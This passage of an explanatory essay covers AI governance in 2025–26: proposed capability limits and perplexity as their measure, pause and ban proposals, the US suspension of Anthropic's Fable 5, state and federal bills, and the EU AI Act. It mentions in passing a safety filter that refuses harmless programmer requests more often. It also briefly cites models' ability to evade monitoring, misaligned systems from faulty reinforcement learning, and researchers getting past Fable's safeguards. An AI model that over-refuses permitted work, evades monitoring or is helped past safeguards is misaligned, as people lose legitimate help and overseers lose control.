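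They go too far when they argue that the stakes justify virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly. A government can't know in advance that a measure will improve the odds, and high stakes also make a harmful measure worse. The same reasoning would justify a total ban as easily as a new office. Their proposal is attractive because it is cheap and reversible, so it can be defended without this argument.

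Preparation can also fail to lead to action, because a government with good information may keep finding reasons to wait for more. One remedy is to write down beforehand which findings would trigger which response.

### Agreed limits and the trouble with measuring them

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, so they want developers to keep competing within these limits. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

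This proposal assumes that AI is beneficial up to some level of ability and that the default outcome gets much worse if developers go beyond what they can monitor. Because the limits would be shared, a careful company would not fall behind by obeying them. But as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. It is probably fairer to call it half finished, since even a strict agreement would first need a way to measure what it limits.

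OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers train a large model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the developer rewards success. Perplexity measures only the first stage. If a model gives probabilities p1, p2, … pN to the N words that actually come next in some unfamiliar text, then

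perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain number. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

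Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and raised three objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

His first objection is that perplexity misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

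Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned systems. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

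The historical figures strongly support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pretraining has improved sharply since then, so a limit would restrict progress more now. The same article adds that companies split text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

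A limit on perplexity might still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable models with equal perplexity. Their general ability rose about half as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% as fast. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a limit. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could cause, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

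Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly proposes tracking the share of model-building work that AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but they give companies more to argue about. If a model is over the limit on one measure and under it on three, the agreement has to specify which counts.

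### Pauses and prohibition

The most restrictive proposals would stop some kinds of AI development. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, during which developers would write shared safety rules. If developers refused to pause, governments should impose a moratorium. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

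The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do so safely, and strong public support. The letter set a deadline instead of conditions like these. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, whose politics are very different from theirs. Companies could go on selling and improving ordinary AI. But the statement doesn't define the point at which a system becomes superintelligent, and developers may not know beforehand that a training run will cross it.

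A ban makes sense to someone who expects superintelligence to be disastrous by default, or who thinks nobody may impose such a risk without the public's consent. The ban has to hold everywhere, and compliance has to be verified, because the countries that obeyed would otherwise leave the technology to those that didn't.

Inspectors would most likely start with chips, since few factories can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size would take 30,000 chips about 100 days. Inspectors could count that many chips, but they would also need to check what the chips were doing without stealing the owner's secrets.

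The threshold would soon be out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year, then after four years a developer could get the same result with about 370 chips, which would fit in one large room. A lasting ban would therefore also have to restrict research into better methods, much of which researchers can do with a whiteboard. A broader ban would come closer to the surveillance that critics of Bostrom's vulnerable world fear. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

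The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Other countries learned how large it was only when senior scientists defected. A ban on superintelligence without inspections could be worse than no ban, since it would hold back the countries that obeyed it and lead the others to hide their progress.

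Another problem with a temporary ban is that chips and ideas accumulate while it lasts. When it ends, developers could make several years of progress within months, unless the agreement also controls how quickly they may resume.

### Cartels and locked-in values

Competitors who meet to decide how fast to improve their products look very much like a cartel. They can call any delay a safety measure, and customers may be unable to tell whether it is one. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research agreement on exhaust pollution to delay equipment that reduced it. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

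American courts are also suspicious of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. An engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Courts might also reject it from AI companies that agreed privately to slow down, so the companies would probably need a law or explicit government permission.

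Karpf makes a related complaint about Amodei, whose company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slower pace. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, but it is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules. An agreement is less like a cartel if outsiders set its limits, newcomers can join on equal terms, and it doesn't cover prices or customers. Sharing methods of testing for dangerous abilities raises hardly any of these problems, but a joint schedule for releasing models raises most of them.

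Coordination could also lock in one group's values. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but someone has to decide on society's behalf. If that body controlled the most capable AI, it could become very hard to remove. A ban would favour people who are content with the world as it is over those who are ill now and hoping for a cure. Yet a race can also lock in values if the winner gains a lasting advantage that nobody chose to give it. The danger comes mainly from decisions that people can't revisit, so it is smaller if agreements expire unless their members renew them.

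### What an optimist could accept

People who expect a good outcome by default see less danger to remove, so they should be more selective about the measures they support. By the earlier test for shaping, (pS − pL) × V > C, a measure is worth its cost only if it eliminates a share of the remaining danger greater than C/[V × (1 − pL)]. The table sets V, the value at stake, at 100.

| Cost of the measure (C) | Share of the danger it must remove if pL = 0.95 | Share of the danger it must remove if pL = 0.30 |
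|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 7% |
| 10 | Impossible | 14% |

An optimist can therefore fairly easily accept measures that impose little burden. Stronger defences may even bring a net benefit, since a hospital with good security is also safer from criminals who don't use AI. Buterin's programme suits people who love technology, and Winter and Bullock expect AI to do more good than harm. Promises and reports are also acceptable if they take up little of a company's time.

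An optimist who expects safety to be easy should also expect agreed limits to slow development very little, because developers who can readily show that their safeguards work will pass each test with almost no delay. The optimist's objection must therefore be that the test will be bad, or that whoever runs it will stop safe systems for other reasons. Those are serious worries, but a well-designed test could address them.

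A prohibition is different because it does the most harm if the optimist is right. Under Jones's or Bostrom's assumptions, delaying safe superintelligence for years would lead to a great many deaths that it could have prevented. Someone who puts pL at 0.95 could still support a short pause to finish a particular test, but would need strong new evidence of danger before supporting an indefinite ban.

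## How hands-off and rules-first policies have fared in the United States and Europe

From January 2025, President Trump's administration removed federal AI rules and tried to stop the states from writing their own, while the European Union (EU) was putting a comprehensive AI law into effect. Neither kept to its plan. By the summer of 2026, the White House was deciding when American companies could release their strongest models, and the EU had postponed a large part of its law.

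### From repeal to a voluntary review

Trump repealed President Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to AFP (2026), that order required companies to share safety test results with the government but relied heavily on voluntary commitments. Neither the order nor Congress had given officials the power to stop a release, so the repeal lost the government information but no authority over releases.

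The states were a bigger obstacle to a hands-off policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump tried again in December, using an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband funding from some states. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order could only put pressure on the states.

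In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

Officials drafted an order on early government access to such models, and several companies planned to send executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China, and Newsday quotes him as saying, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He signed a weaker version on 2 June without a ceremony. An earlier draft had set the voluntary review at 90 days, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order cut it to 30.

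Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with hacking. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse for government and industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

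The plan to repair software faster was a sensible response to Mythos, and most defenders of light regulation could accept it. But the order didn't say what officials should do if they came to think a model already on sale was dangerous, a question they faced ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave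 no details of the national security concern.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw in the safeguards was serious, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor software flaws.

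Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable had given the researchers something new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company was judging its own product, but it named the other models, so outsiders could repeat the test. The government never published comparable evidence. Based on the public evidence, the response looks out of proportion to the danger.

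The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department most likely relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. It had already used this method to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The regulations could clearly cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, but a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

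Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department's head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls. None of this proves that the controls were a punishment, but a published standard would have made it easier for the government to show that they weren't.

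On 26 June officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the Commerce Secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also refused harmless requests from programmers more often, a minor inconvenience for customers that continued after the dispute ended.

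### Approval without a licensing law

OpenAI had its own new model, GPT-5.6, ready during the standoff. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a few partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the company objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for general release. OpenAI had asked for this permission even though no law required it.

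By then some in the industry wanted the kind of regulation Biden had favoured, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that Trump's order called for but decided not to publish it, whereas Biden's order had been public. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An AI policy consultant asked the government some basic questions about it in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

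In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. He says no single step amounted to licensing, but a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic would be unwise to refuse a request. He made the same case in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, when outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

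Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework disclaims any restriction on released open models, which anyone can download. This informal system depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Chinese developers have little reason to care about that, so the government has most control over the companies that already cooperate with it.

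Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord six companies signed in September was also voluntary, though its text allowed that turning its steps into law might make sense over time. In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

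The government's testers have become somewhat less independent of politics. The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same office can influence both a model's test results and its release, a company that loses a dispute has no independent judgement to appeal to.

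### What each side makes of the American record

Critics of laissez-faire blame the ban on a failure to prepare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, thought the chaotic ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI. On this reading, officials had opposed AI rules for almost a year and a half, so when a model frightened them, they had none to follow and used whatever law was available. *Radical Optionality* argued for preparing early to avoid this kind of scramble.

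But the government knew about Fable, because Anthropic had spent the weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with American officials. Anthropic and the officials lacked an agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before anyone withdrew a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon method would score low on the first measure if weaker models really could do the same. Officials and companies could have agreed on such a scale in 2025 without slowing anyone down.

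Defenders of laissez-faire see the controls as an example of how arbitrarily governments use power over AI. The Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and complains that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence. The James Madison Institute had warned before the controls that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its models, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power. The promises were sensible and built on earlier cooperation, but an official with the same leverage could ask for something worse. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a new model before an election.

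Congress had passed no licensing law for AI, which is a difficulty for this reading. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully impose licensing without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department got a similar result through general export law, and Anthropic complied within hours. Leaving AI to general law therefore leaves it subject to broad national security powers, and not only to customers and the courts. A consistent defender of laissez-faire would have to support narrowing those powers and oppose new ones.

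These events show that a government committed to leaving AI alone may still intervene because of what the models can do. They also show that a leading model can be halted, at least while it runs on its developer's computers.

The Fable episode can't settle whether the same officials would have behaved better under a statute. The critics' argument against laissez-faire depends on officials acting arbitrarily much more often in such cases without a statute than with one. Defenders of laissez-faire think the two rates are close, or that a statute would lead officials to intervene more often. The Fable controls are a single example of how officials act without a statute, an unusual one because of the feud with the Pentagon, and they provide no evidence of how officials act with one. Nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable in those 18 days, so the episode also can't show whether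 the controls prevented any harm.

### Attempts at standing rules

California and New York passed AI laws while the federal government was trying to prevent such state rules. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

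Neither state requires a developer to get approval before a release, so these laws give officials far less power than the federal government took in June. Compliance probably costs the leading companies little, because they already published safety policies. The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue brings in about every 11 minutes. The public can learn what a company has promised through a law like this, but it would not have resolved the dispute over Fable.

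Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a regulator run by the AI industry itself. The usual American model is FINRA, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel violators, all under the supervision of a government agency. A similar body for AI could pay enough to attract experts and could update its tests without waiting for Congress. But it would be unusually vulnerable to regulatory capture because it would oversee its own members. Government supervision is a safeguard and is also legally necessary. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm until its supervising agency had reviewed the decision. Congress hasn't created a similar body for AI.

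Congress has come closer to acting than before 2026, but it hasn't passed a law on advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on 23 July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

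Senators were negotiating a stronger bill. The draft described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, taking 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by the count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects hearings and subpoenas on how the administration has handled AI. But Trump can still veto their bills, and Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override him.

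*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
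| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act had promised uniform national standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, hasn't formally joined the new one. Only the SAFE AI Act has supporters in both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, so for most of those 18 months the United States would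 have few of the standards that should govern their use.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. Critics of early regulation can point out that the Commission did not foresee how important these models would become, while supporters can answer that Europe was able to cover them in the same law because a bill was already in progress.

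Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

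The Act also gives the Commission a specific legal power, which American officials lacked in June, to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The developer has procedural rights and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic said it wanted this kind of statutory process. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about whether officials will use them fairly. In the meantime, European customers lost access to Fable 5 because of an American order.

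The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatures are some early evidence that most leading developers found the duties tolerable, but they don't show that the developers carry out those duties well.

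In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the older part of the law, which covers high-risk uses, and the European Parliament and member governments agreed to a delay in 2026. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The main reason was that the Act relies on detailed technical standards that companies can follow to comply, and the bodies writing them were late. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause.

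Enforcing duties that nobody could yet interpret would have been worse than delaying them. Still, the delay put companies that had spent money to be ready on time at a disadvantage to those that had waited, which gives everyone less reason to prepare for the next deadline. The delay also weakens the claim that early rules give businesses certainty. The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, which cover far fewer companies and depend less on the missing standards.

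Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024 and three from Europe, and put American private investment in AI that year at $109 billion. Critics often blame European regulation for this gap, but the AI Act can't have caused most of it, because its duties for general-purpose models started only in August 2025. Europe is also held back by more expensive energy and scarcer venture capital, which was a problem in the internet's early years too. Expectations of strict rules may have discouraged some investors before the duties began. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute at the time was over data protection.

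A month after the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion, mostly from European and American investors, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML contributing the largest share. The deal shows that investors will still put large sums into a European developer that has to comply with the Act. The Act may still have discouraged other founders, and nobody can count the start-ups they decided not to launch.
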